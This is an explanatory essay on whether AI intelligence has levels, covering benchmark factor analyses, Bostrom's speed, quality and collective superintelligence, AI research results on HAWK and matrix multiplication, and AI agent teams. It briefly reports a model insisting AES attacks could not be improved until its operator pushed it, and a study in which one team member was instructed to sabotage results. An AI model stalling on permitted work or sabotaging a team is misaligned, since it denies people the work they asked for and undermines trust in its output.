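In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kevin Kelly (2017) rejects levels of intelligence altogether. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions, which makes "smarter than humans" a meaningless phrase. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but is dim in other respects. Kelly expects AI to be similar, because engineers always face trade-offs and a general-purpose machine can't outperform specialised ones. After two centuries of industry, machines as a class surpass all our physical abilities, but no single machine beats an average person at everything.

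Measuring intelligence on many dimensions makes some comparisons impossible, but not all. If a system were at least as good as every human on each dimension, and better on some, it would be smarter however we weighted the dimensions. Kelly's case therefore depends on the trade-offs, which apply most clearly when resources are fixed. For a given price, a van can't be both the fastest and the roomiest vehicle, but an expensive new van can be faster and roomier than an old car. Similarly, a data centre can use far more energy and hardware than a brain. Trade-offs may stop a general AI from beating the best specialised AI of the same cost, but they don't prevent it from beating people at everything. Kelly's claim that no single entity will do so is a forecast, and it has held so far.

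Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made a related criticism of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, objecting that it treats intelligence as a potentially infinite quantity with a single, well-defined value. *Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Bostrom explicitly rejects such a scale. Bostrom imagines learning that a future AI has an IQ of 6,455 and says this would tell us almost nothing about what it could do, since it might only be very good at IQ tests. The book also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, based on speed, number of members and quality.

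Davis's more serious point is that Bostrom's argument may still need the single scale. Bostrom expects AI to pass quickly from human to superhuman intelligence, and models the rate of improvement as

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance,

where optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. The forum post suggests giving each ability its own recalcitrance. Then an AI might improve rapidly at programming but slowly at choosing which experiments are worth running. The post still expects fast progress overall unless the abilities that matter for further improvement hit a bottleneck. This is a reasonable repair, but it concedes much of Davis's point, because the speed of the transition now depends on whether there is a bottleneck and the formula can't tell us that.

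### Testing for one general ability

Psychologists have studied the same question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers can now treat AI models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme possibilities, that each benchmark measures a separate ability or that a single ability accounts for everything the benchmarks have in common.

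To see which is closer to the truth, researchers calculate how much of the variation in scores a single factor can explain. If *n* benchmarks all have the same correlation *r* with one another, the largest factor explains a share of (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. For five benchmarks, the share ranges from 20% if they are unrelated to 100% if they are perfectly correlated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports a share of 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. The share would be the same if every pair of benchmarks had a correlation of 0.875. In people, the share is typically 40% to 60%.

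Other studies also find a dominant factor. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac (2024) found one factor that explained about 66% of the variation among 591 models. The figure was 75% in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covered 156 models and ten benchmarks, and 81.5% in *AGC-Bench* (2026), which measured the creativity of 83 models in six domains.

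There may also be smaller factors. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70% of the variation, but up to three factors were larger than chance would produce. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models that found separate factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, though the three were correlated.

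A dominant factor may not reflect a single ability inside the models. If we test children aged five to fifteen on running, throwing and arithmetic, the scores will correlate strongly because older children do better at all three. Newer AI models likewise tend to beat older ones at everything, and Krakauer warns that this inflates the correlations, and overlapping training data may do the same. Release date can't be the whole explanation, because the factor's share was 92% among eight models from a period of about a year. But differences in size could have the same effect. In the analysis of 29 models, comprehension correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Ilić and Gignac prefer the term general *achievement*, since a model can score well by having learned a great deal.

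Krakauer also reports that the general factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% in 2023–24 to 64% after September 2024, when developers began releasing models specialised in reasoning. But the later figure comes from only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a change. By then, models were also scoring close to the maximum on some of the benchmarks, and when every model scores about 95%, the remaining differences are mostly noise. The larger study of 156 models found a share of 75%, which suggests that the general factor has not disappeared.

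### How uneven ability fits with a general factor

A strong general factor is compatible with reports of models that prove theorems but fail at simple tasks, because correlations depend on how models compare with one another and not on how hard each task is for people. Suppose three models score 90, 94 and 98 on a mathematics test and 10, 14 and 18 on a vision test. The scores correlate perfectly and one factor explains all the variation, but all three models are excellent at mathematics and terrible at vision. Factor analysis therefore can't show whether a model's profile resembles a human's. That requires tests that people have also taken or that most people find easy.

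*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question. Some of this drop comes from requiring several correct answers, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. People make mistakes too, so the fairest comparison would be with people who also have to be right every time.

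Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than on questions about text and symbols. The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, so it is better for finding weaknesses than for estimating how often models fail in ordinary use.

ARC-AGI-3 shows that a score also depends on what counts as part of the system. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. An adapted setup works like the settings OpenAI changed for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one, and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes.

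People can solve all of these games, so the model matches them on the adapted setup but not on the standard one. The adapted setup seems fair for measuring what a complete product can do, since human players also remember their earlier reasoning. The standard setup is better for comparing models under the same conditions.

Neither score shows whether the model is an AGI. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the earlier model's result impressive but not proof of AGI, and expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. The games test part of ARC Prize's definition of AGI, the ability to learn something unfamiliar efficiently, but the full definition covers any skill a human can acquire.

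### What a level tells a forecaster

A level is a useful summary when abilities rise together. The factor analyses suggest that a model that beats another on several benchmarks will probably beat it on the next one too. A forecaster can therefore learn something about a new model's rank from a few tests, although this is less reliable for tasks unlike any in the sample.

A forecast of when AI will reach a level depends heavily on how that level is defined, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes much of the apparent disagreement about dates to differences in definition. Suppose two forecasters agree that AI will match the median person in most abilities by 2027 and in all of them by 2035. If one defines AGI as matching the median person in most abilities and the other requires every ability, their dates for AGI will be eight years apart.

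A level also doesn't show how reliable a system is, which matters more for some tasks than for others. If a system succeeds at a task half the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, but only a 0.1% chance of succeeding all ten times. One success is enough in mathematics, where people or software can check a proof and throw away the failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark and helped solve longstanding open problems. An agent that pays a company's bills unsupervised has to be right every time, because trying again doesn't reverse a payment to the wrong account. To predict when AI will take over a particular job, a forecaster should therefore ask which abilities the job needs, how often the system fails at them, and whether anyone can easily catch the failures.

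## Superintelligence by speed and by quality

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* divides superintelligence into three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on LessWrong, summarises:

- A *speed superintelligence* can do what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that work together.
- A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot.

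Each form suits different tasks, but Bostrom claims that each could create the others, so in the long run they could all do the same things. For example, a fast mind could spend centuries of its own time designing a better mind, and a better mind could design faster hardware.

A fast mind of human ability can do only what humans could do with more time, so it can build a quality superintelligence only if people could eventually have built one themselves. There is little evidence about how quickly one form would lead to another. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* said that nobody had formally modelled smarter agents producing still smarter ones. Researchers have since proposed such models, but Genewein and colleagues still call the dynamics poorly understood. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) mentions that the researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence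 of a strong link between spending on a technology and its rate of progress.

### A thousand times faster

A mind running at 1,000 times human speed would do as much thinking in one day as a person does in about two years and nine months. A glass that falls from a table one metre high takes just under half a second to reach the floor, which this mind would experience as seven and a half minutes. A one-minute wait for a colleague's answer would feel like almost 17 hours. Bostrom suggests that such a mind might cope by being very small or by living in a virtual world.

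The usual reason to expect fast artificial minds is that electronic components are about ten million times faster than neurons. But a mind's speed also depends on how many steps it needs. If a computer needs 10,000 sequential steps to do what a brain does in one, the ten-million-fold advantage shrinks to a thousandfold.

Most projects also involve waiting. Suppose a project takes a person 100 days, of which 90 are thinking and 10 are waiting for experiments. The fast mind finishes the thinking in about two hours, but the project still takes just over ten days, so the overall gain is less than tenfold. In general, if thinking takes up a share *p* of the time and the mind is *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

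1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If thinking takes up a fraction *p* of a project's time, and a mind does that thinking *s* times faster, the overall speedup can never exceed 1/(1 − *p*), however large *s* is. Computer engineers call this rule Amdahl's law. Even if a project is 99% thinking, an infinitely fast mind would finish it only 100 times faster.

A fast mind could raise the limit by running experiments in parallel, choosing them better or replacing them with simulations. Genewein and colleagues point out that some experiments are hard to replace because nobody can simulate the weather, a living organism or an economy precisely enough. Building things also takes time, which would slow efforts to improve AI by making better chips. Even a researcher who works entirely on computers has to wait for large experiments to finish, and thinking faster would not shorten a month-long training run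 needed to test an idea.

More hardware doesn't necessarily make a single mind faster. A language model writes its reasoning one piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on the ones before it. Extra machines can run more chains of reasoning in parallel, but a single chain speeds up only if its steps do. *Superintelligence 5* compares two ways to speed up a search for a fact on the internet. A person working ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would be only a bit faster than one. The growth in computing power is therefore better evidence for large numbers of copies than for very fast minds.

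### A dog's mind at high speed

In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. At 1,000 times normal speed, those thousand years would take one year. Most people intuitively expect that the dog would still not know any algebra. If so, speed lets a mind do more of what it can already do but does not give it new abilities. Wilks (2019) similarly argues that it is hard to connect a program's speed as such with any advance in intelligence.

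The thought experiment is weaker evidence that a fast human mind would achieve little. People, unlike dogs, can write down what they learn and build on it, and doing so led from Newton's laws of motion to general relativity in about 220 years. One fast person would lack the variety of a scientific community and would have to wait for experiments, but could still make a lot of progress.

A fast AI might resemble either the dog or the scientist, depending on whether it can keep and build on what it learns. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning as a clear practical limitation of present models. OpenAI's model scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning, which suggests how much this can matter.

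### The argument from chimpanzees

The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines it as at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent", which is circular because it does not explain "qualitatively". Bostrom relies mainly on comparisons, including one between people who have a particular mental ability and people who lack it. Looking for ten times as long does not help someone with face blindness recognise a friend. Perhaps all humans lack other abilities in the same way, such as seeing the structure of a large program as easily as we see a room.

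Bostrom's other comparison is between humans and other animals. With chimpanzees as the example, the argument goes like this:

1. Humans dominate the Earth and chimpanzees do not.
2. This is because humans have better minds.
3. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, but has the same general plan.
4. A fairly modest change to a brain can therefore make an enormous difference to what its owner can do.
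5. Human minds are not the best possible minds.
6. A modest improvement on the human mind could therefore make another enormous difference.

Nobody disputes that humans dominate other animals, and the similarity between human and animal brains is well established. Bostrom's 2009 essay *Superintelligence* argues by elimination that humans dominate because of their minds, since human muscles are not especially strong, nor human teeth especially sharp. Brundage reports Bostrom's view that human minds are not the best possible, and that humans are the dumbest animals capable of building a global community. If civilisation arose almost as soon as evolution produced a brain that could support it, that brain would be near the upper limit of intelligence only by coincidence.

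The argument also affects how quickly AI might surpass humans. *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a scenario in which AI gains two points of intelligence a year and takes 70 years to go from a "village idiot" to Einstein. Bostrom, following Yudkowsky, thinks the gap between those two is probably smaller than the one between Einstein and a superintelligence. If the human range were only four points wide, AI would cross it in two years at the same rate.

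Brundage quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suggested in 2015 that intelligence may run into a wall of exponentially growing complexity. That might explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent, although their brains are bigger than ours. These animals show that brain size alone is not enough. This is compatible with the chimpanzee argument, because a better design might still help. Such a wall is a real possibility, but the comparison with animals doesn't show that it lies just above human level.

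*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* objects that Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean three things: the whole range of human mental abilities, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction and planning. Humans differ from chimpanzees in many abilities, including language, teaching and planning. An AI that improved on us only in planning would not have made a comparable step.

The most serious objection is that human achievement depends on accumulated culture. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people lived without farming or writing, so better brains alone did not produce science. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the recent growth in human abilities to culture and the division of labour, and remark that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had also had to farm, hunt or gather. On this view, much of the gap between a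 modern human and a chimpanzee is stored knowledge, and a slightly better mind with the same knowledge might be only slightly more capable.

The standard reply is that chimpanzees cannot take up human culture even when people offer it to them. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a chimpanzee called Gua alongside their infant son, and she never learned to speak. No ape has learned to read a textbook either, and reading is a fairer test than speech because apes have limited control of their voices. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* considers whether minds below human level cannot use stored knowledge at all, but notes that this would not explain the sudden jump.

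This reply preserves the claim that better minds made the difference, but it weakens the analogy with AI. If humans pulled ahead by crossing one threshold, the ability to build on what others have learned, then that threshold explains the size of the gap. Another enormous gap would require another threshold above us, and comparing humans with chimpanzees can't show whether one exists. The comparison is a good reason to take quality superintelligence seriously as a possibility, but it tells us little about how large or how likely the next step is.

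### Telling a better mind from a faster one

With unlimited time, the difference between speed and quality disappears for any task that a computer can do, because a person with enough paper can carry out any program by hand. A language model with a trillion parameters needs roughly two trillion arithmetic operations for each small piece of text it writes, so at one operation a second the person would need about 63,000 years per piece. The person's answer would match the model's, though the person might not understand it.

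The person would also need to have the program. Without it, they could still search blindly. A proof is a string of symbols, so someone who tries every string in order of length will eventually find any proof that exists. But with 50 symbols, each extra character multiplies the number of strings by 50, so a searcher who is 1,000 times faster can only cover strings less than two characters longer in the same time. Genewein and colleagues note that adding computing power to a naive search fails on nearly all realistic problems, even chess, and that the big gains come from searching more efficiently. A better mind, in this sense, has to consider far fewer possibilities.

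Researchers can test whether two minds differ in speed or quality by giving them the same tasks and recording how often each succeeds after a minute, an hour and a day. If the weaker mind reaches the same results but always takes ten times as long, they differ only in speed. If its results level off below the other's, they differ in quality. The test can't show what would happen with more time than it allows. The outcome can also depend on the task. On *Humanity's First Exam*, a 2026 set of questions that are easy for people, extra reasoning time helped models much less with pictures than with text, which suggests that lack of time is not the main reason they struggle with pictures.

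Time can sometimes make up for quality. A laboratory with an imprecise instrument can average 100 measurements to cut the random error to a tenth. But averaging doesn't correct a calibration error, and more thinking may not help a mind that keeps starting from the same wrong idea.

### The advantages of digital minds

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence and expect all of them to grow with computing power. The support for each is partly observation and partly extrapolation:

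| Advantage | Observed | Extrapolated |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Models take in several books in seconds | Equally fast action in the physical world |
| Processing speed | More computing power buys more reasoning, in longer chains or in parallel | A mind of general human ability that thinks 1,000 times faster |
| Memory | Models memorise large parts of the internet | Working memory far beyond that of present systems |
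| Independence from hardware | The same model runs on different computers | An AI that moves between very different machines while it is thinking |
| Copying | Exact copies of a program and its memory, which people can pause and restart | Benefits that keep growing with billions of copies |
| Shared experience | Copies pool their learning signals during training | Copies that keep learning from one another throughout their working lives |

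These advantages let a mind take in more, remember more, work faster or run in more places, but none is directly an advantage in quality. Bostrom's list of digital advantages includes two that bear on quality more directly. Engineers can edit software, and they can give it specialised machinery for subjects that people have to work through by slow general reasoning, much as our brains have specialised machinery for vision.

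High bandwidth might even be a disadvantage. Genewein and colleagues discuss an argument by Neil Lawrence that humans think in deep abstractions because we can communicate so little at a time. Someone who can pass on only a few sentences has to work out what matters, while a machine that can transmit everything it has seen has less need to do this and may never learn how. Training on human text seems to give models many of our abstractions anyway, but Genewein and colleagues are unsure whether that is enough.

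### The attack on HAWK

In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method for proving that a message is genuine). A team that included Leiden University researchers had designed HAWK to resist future quantum computers, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), a group of agents running Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher in charge was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave project management advice.

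HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice, but they did not know whether anyone could find one efficiently. One Mythos agent rejected the idea as infeasible, and another then made it work. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected computation needed to recover a secret key fell from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. Larger versions remain impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long for the same security, which removes much of its appeal. Its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com (September 2026).

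Two years is 292 times as long as 60 hours, but Mythos did not necessarily think 292 times faster than the experts, because the reviewers did not work on HAWK day and night and the 60 hours are not the sum of each agent's time. If experts had spent a total of 600 hours looking for this symmetry, the gap would be tenfold at most. The case shows that a group of agents can complete and check a research project in days.

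Checking was quick because anyone can run the attack and see whether it recovers the key. Mythos also sped up an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, by a factor of 200 to 800. It found that improvement in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct, and faster thinking by the model could not have shortened their checking.

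The HAWK attack is evidence of quality because it shows that a model can find an important idea that specialists have missed. But the idea built on a theorem that people had already proved, and cryptographers could follow it once they saw it, so the model was not as far above them as humans are above chimpanzees. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, says the HAWK and AES results differ greatly in quality.

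The two results are weaker evidence about generality, since both come from cryptography. They also show that Claude was weak at judging which problems were worth trying. It at first insisted that nobody could improve the attacks on AES, and its operator had to keep telling it to look for something worth publishing.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A matrix is a table of numbers. The obvious way to multiply two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about *n*<sup>2.81</sup>, and mathematicians have since looked for the smallest possible exponent. The exponent cannot be below 2, because the answer has *n*<sup>2</sup> entries. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

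Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, outlines the two machine-generated papers with which OpenAI settled the question of matrix multiplication's exponent in the autumn of 2026. The first, dated 2 October, showed that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable. The second, dated 24 November, proved that no method can do better. OpenAI also used Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, to write out the proof that the exponent is 9/4.

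Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives a new proof of the October result that makes its central trick easier to see. Suppose we want to multiply a polynomial *A* by several others, *P*<sub>1</sub>, *P*<sub>2</sub> and so on. Pass multiplies *A* by differences instead, such as *P*<sub>1</sub> − *zP*<sub>2</sub> and *P*<sub>2</sub> − *zP*<sub>3</sub>, where the factor *z* shifts a polynomial by one place. If we shift the results suitably and add them up, everything in the middle cancels. Only the first and last products remain, with a row of zeros between them. We can read off the first product and recover the others by subtraction, and the row of zeros has room for part of one extra product. In this way, *c* multiplications give *c* + 2 results. Repeating the trick in many variables gives methods for multiplying matrices with any exponent above

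(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(*c* − 1)) / log(1 + 2/*c*).

This is about 2.367 for *c* = 10, already below the record of 2.371 from before OpenAI's work, and approaches 9/4 as *c* grows.

The publication dates don't show how fast the model thinks, because they leave out how many copies ran and for how long. The history of the problem is more informative about quality. Between 1990 and 2024, researchers refined one family of methods and lowered the exponent from about 2.376 to 2.371. At that rate they would have reached 2.25 in about a thousand years, if those methods could get there at all. A community that thought 1,000 times faster might have needed a year. The model used a different method, as we would expect from a better mind, although a person might also have found it soon afterward.

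Wide knowledge is another possible explanation. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses a different OpenAI proof, which starts where Yuen's own paper stopped. The proof gets further by using techniques that experts in two other fields probably know between them. A model trained on work from all of these fields can make connections that few people know enough to make, even if it reasons no better than they do.

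Mathematicians also understood the October result quickly. Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) appeared on 27 October and Pass's proof three days later. The November proof is harder, since it is 111 pages long and relies on companion papers. Even so, Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that two outside mathematicians found in it the solution to another old problem, which OpenAI had not noticed. The model was ahead of human experts at finding these proofs, but people can follow its work and build on it, as no chimpanzee can with Strassen's work.

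The result also illustrates a limit on Bostrom's claim that one form of superintelligence can create another. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, so a practical improvement would have made AI faster. But Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic", meaning it saves work only on matrices far too large for any real computer.

A list of solved problems is weak evidence of generality unless we also know about the failures. After an earlier set of ten solutions, OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success, though it had not spent much on each and could use far more computing power (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). In mathematics, a computer can also check the answer, as one did with HAWK. A broader test would have to include work that a computer cannot check,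 such as negotiating a treaty or raising a child, and people would have to agree on what counts as doing that work better.

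## Teams of AI agents as a collective intelligence

A group has collective intelligence if it can do better than its best member alone. Bostrom's collective superintelligence would be a very strong form of it. Researchers can test for collective intelligence more directly than for most proposed types of AI, because they can run AI agents as a team and separately, then compare the results.

### Beating the best member

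Psychologists who study human teams say a group has *weak synergy* when it beats its average member and *strong synergy* when it at least matches its best one. Suppose three people settle yes-or-no questions by majority vote. One is right 90% of the time, the other two are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right 79.2% of the time, which is better than the members' average of 70% but well below the best member's 90%. This group has weak synergy but no collective intelligence, because its best member would be right more often alone.

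The comparison also has to account for differences in resources. Ten agents that each answer different customers finish ten times sooner than one agent, but one agent with ten times as long would have given much the same answers, so the team's only advantage is working in parallel. To rule out this explanation, researchers can give a single agent as much computing power as the whole team, or run the same number of agents separately and keep the best result.

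The parts of a distributed intelligence are in separate places and none contains the whole, but they need not be minds. A large language model may run on dozens of chips, none of which could answer a question by itself, so there is no best member for the whole system to outperform. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) give an example with human parts, a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy.

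### Independent and shared errors

A majority vote among three voters who are each right 70% of the time can be right more often than any one of them. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7<sup>3</sup> = 0.343 and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7<sup>2</sup> × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With eleven such voters, this rises to 92.2%. If the voters always err together, the majority is right 70% of the time, however many voters there are.

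Most real groups fall in between. Suppose that on half the questions all the voters copy the same source, which is also right 70% of the time, and on the other half they err independently. Three voters then reach 74.2% accuracy and eleven reach 81.1%. Adding more voters can't raise accuracy above 85%, because the shared source is wrong on 15% of all questions. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) calls this remaining error the shared-failure floor.

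A group gains most from members who make mistakes on different questions. If no two of the three voters are ever wrong on the same question, the majority is always right, whereas independent errors would sometimes coincide.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second comparison, of 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer will also attract people. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even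 when their companies and designs differed. Using models from several companies is therefore a weaker safeguard against shared errors than it looks, and it may become weaker as models improve.

A vote is especially likely to fail when the voters who are wrong agree on the same answer. If six of fifteen voters are right, they win when the other nine split evenly among three wrong answers, but lose when the nine agree. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Giving more weight to the better models might have helped, but someone would first have had to identify them.

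### Counting copies

Copies of one model are even more alike than models from different companies. Whether they count as one mind or many depends on the purpose of counting. For example, a court may count them by their goals, and a philosopher by threads of conversation. For collective intelligence, the useful number is how many independent members the copies are equivalent to.

Statisticians have a formula for the simplest case, in which a group averages its members' estimates. If *N* equally accurate estimates have errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, their average is as accurate as the average of

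*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, ten copies are worth 1.8 independent members and a million copies are worth two. If the copies always make identical errors, a million are worth one. The answer to "one or many?" is thus a matter of degree, and it changes with the task and with what each copy has read. Anchan and Sen describe a related theoretical result, in which copies of one model soon stop adding information while mixed groups keep gaining.

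The formula covers only groups that pool separate answers. Copies can also divide a task or improve on each other's attempts, and high correlation hinders this less.

A single model may even contain something like a team. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and Evans and colleagues report that in two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, this chain is full of debates between distinct perspectives that question and correct one another. Nobody trained the models to debate, but rewarding a model only for correct answers increased the behavior. Experiments that amplified these debates indicated that they account for the models' advantage on hard problems.

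The debate contributes to the answer, but the voices hardly count as members of a group. They share one set of parameters and one text, and no voice has its own score to compare with the whole's. Much the same is true of a person who argues both sides of a question before deciding. Researchers could test this by giving each voice a separate copy of the model and separate notes, then comparing each copy's answers with the debate's. Evans and colleagues also describe agents that already have this separation, because they split into copies, give the copies subtasks and merge the results.

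They then argue that the next great rise in intelligence will come from societies of people and AI agents, because earlier ones came from social inventions such as language, writing and bureaucracy. This is an argument from analogy, and their own description of language models weakens it. If a model is a compressed record of what people have told one another, a single model already holds much of what people once needed a society to store.

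### When a team is an agent

A group agent is an organised group that we can treat as having beliefs and goals of its own. In *Group Agency* (2011), the standard account, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit say that such a group must form beliefs and goals, keep them reasonably consistent, and act on them. Staying consistent is difficult because a group can contradict itself even when each of its members is consistent.

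A group of AI agents can hold a view that most of its members reject. Suppose three agents have to decide whether to release a software update, which they should do only if it is both safe and useful. The first thinks it is both, the second thinks it is safe but useless, and the third thinks it is useful but unsafe. A majority therefore thinks the update is safe and a majority thinks it is useful, but a majority also opposes releasing it. If the group votes on all three questions, its views will be inconsistent. If it votes only on safety and usefulness and bases the decision on those results, it will release an update that two of its three members oppose.

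A team might therefore be a group agent if it keeps a shared record of its conclusions and has a rule for resolving contradictions, but not if it only counts votes on each question. When one lead agent makes every decision, the team acts consistently, but perhaps only because its leader does. Genewein and colleagues expect that more capable systems could form clearer examples of group agents, such as fully automated companies with aims distinct from those of their members.

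Group agency and collective intelligence can each occur without the other. A company can have settled aims and still make worse decisions than its best employee would. The three independent voters do better together than any of them does alone, but the group has no aims of its own.

### A general factor in human groups

In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues reported in *Science* that human groups have something like a general intelligence. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, a range of tasks that included puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor explained more than 40% of the variation. This factor correlated only weakly with the average intelligence of the members (0.15) and the intelligence of the cleverest member (0.19). It correlated somewhat more strongly with members' skill at reading emotions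 from photographs of eyes (0.26), and groups in which people took turns speaking more evenly also did better.

Other psychologists disputed both halves of the finding. In 2017 Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three studies with 312 people and found that individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. The same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data and argued that the data did not support a general factor. In a 2021 meta-analysis of 22 studies covering 1,356 groups, Christoph Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, found a robust factor. They concluded that how a group worked together predicted its collective intelligence better than its members' skills did. The factor now looks fairly secure, but how much it depends on having clever members is less settled, partly because the largest analysis comes from researchers who helped to propose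 the idea.

Even a well-established collective intelligence factor would not show that groups outperform their best members. The factor comes from comparing groups with one another, so it could appear even if every group in a study did worse than its best member.

According to the psychological research that Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) review in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, human teams reliably perform at their expert's level once they know who the expert is. Pappu and colleagues tested whether teams of language models do the same. Four models discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted. The researchers measured the relative synergy gap, which is the best member's score minus the team's, divided by the best member's. If the best member scores 80% and the team 60%, the gap is 25%.

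On five benchmarks of knowledge, science and mathematics, the gap ranged from 6.3% to 41.1%. The teams also fell short in a classic exercise that involves ranking 15 items by their usefulness to survivors of a yacht fire, even when the others knew that one model had the coast guard's reasoning. Telling the team who its expert was helped only a little. The transcripts suggest that this was because the models tended to settle on a position between the expert's view and everyone else's. Larger teams compromised more and did worse. Compromising also protected teams when one member had instructions to sabotage the result, because it reduced the saboteur's influence.

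These teams had to agree on a single answer through conversation, which makes poor use of an expert who is already right. Many AI teams instead split up a task or check results against external evidence.

### The agent scaling study

The broadest comparison of such designs is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study from Google and MIT that its authors revised in 2026. It covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and an architecture. There were nine models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and six benchmarks of tasks that take many steps. The five architectures were:

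- a *single agent*
- an *independent* team, whose members never communicate and whose answers a program joins together
- a *centralised* team, in which a lead agent hands out work and checks it
- a *decentralised* team, whose members debate as equals
- a *hybrid* team, with a lead agent and some direct contact between the others

Teams and single agents had the same tools, instructions and total reasoning budget. Each agent in a team of four could therefore do far less reasoning than an agent working alone, which makes the comparison demanding for teams.

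The effect of working in a team depended enormously on the task. The last two columns show how far each kind of team's success rate rose or fell relative to the single agent's:

| Benchmark | Single agent's success | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
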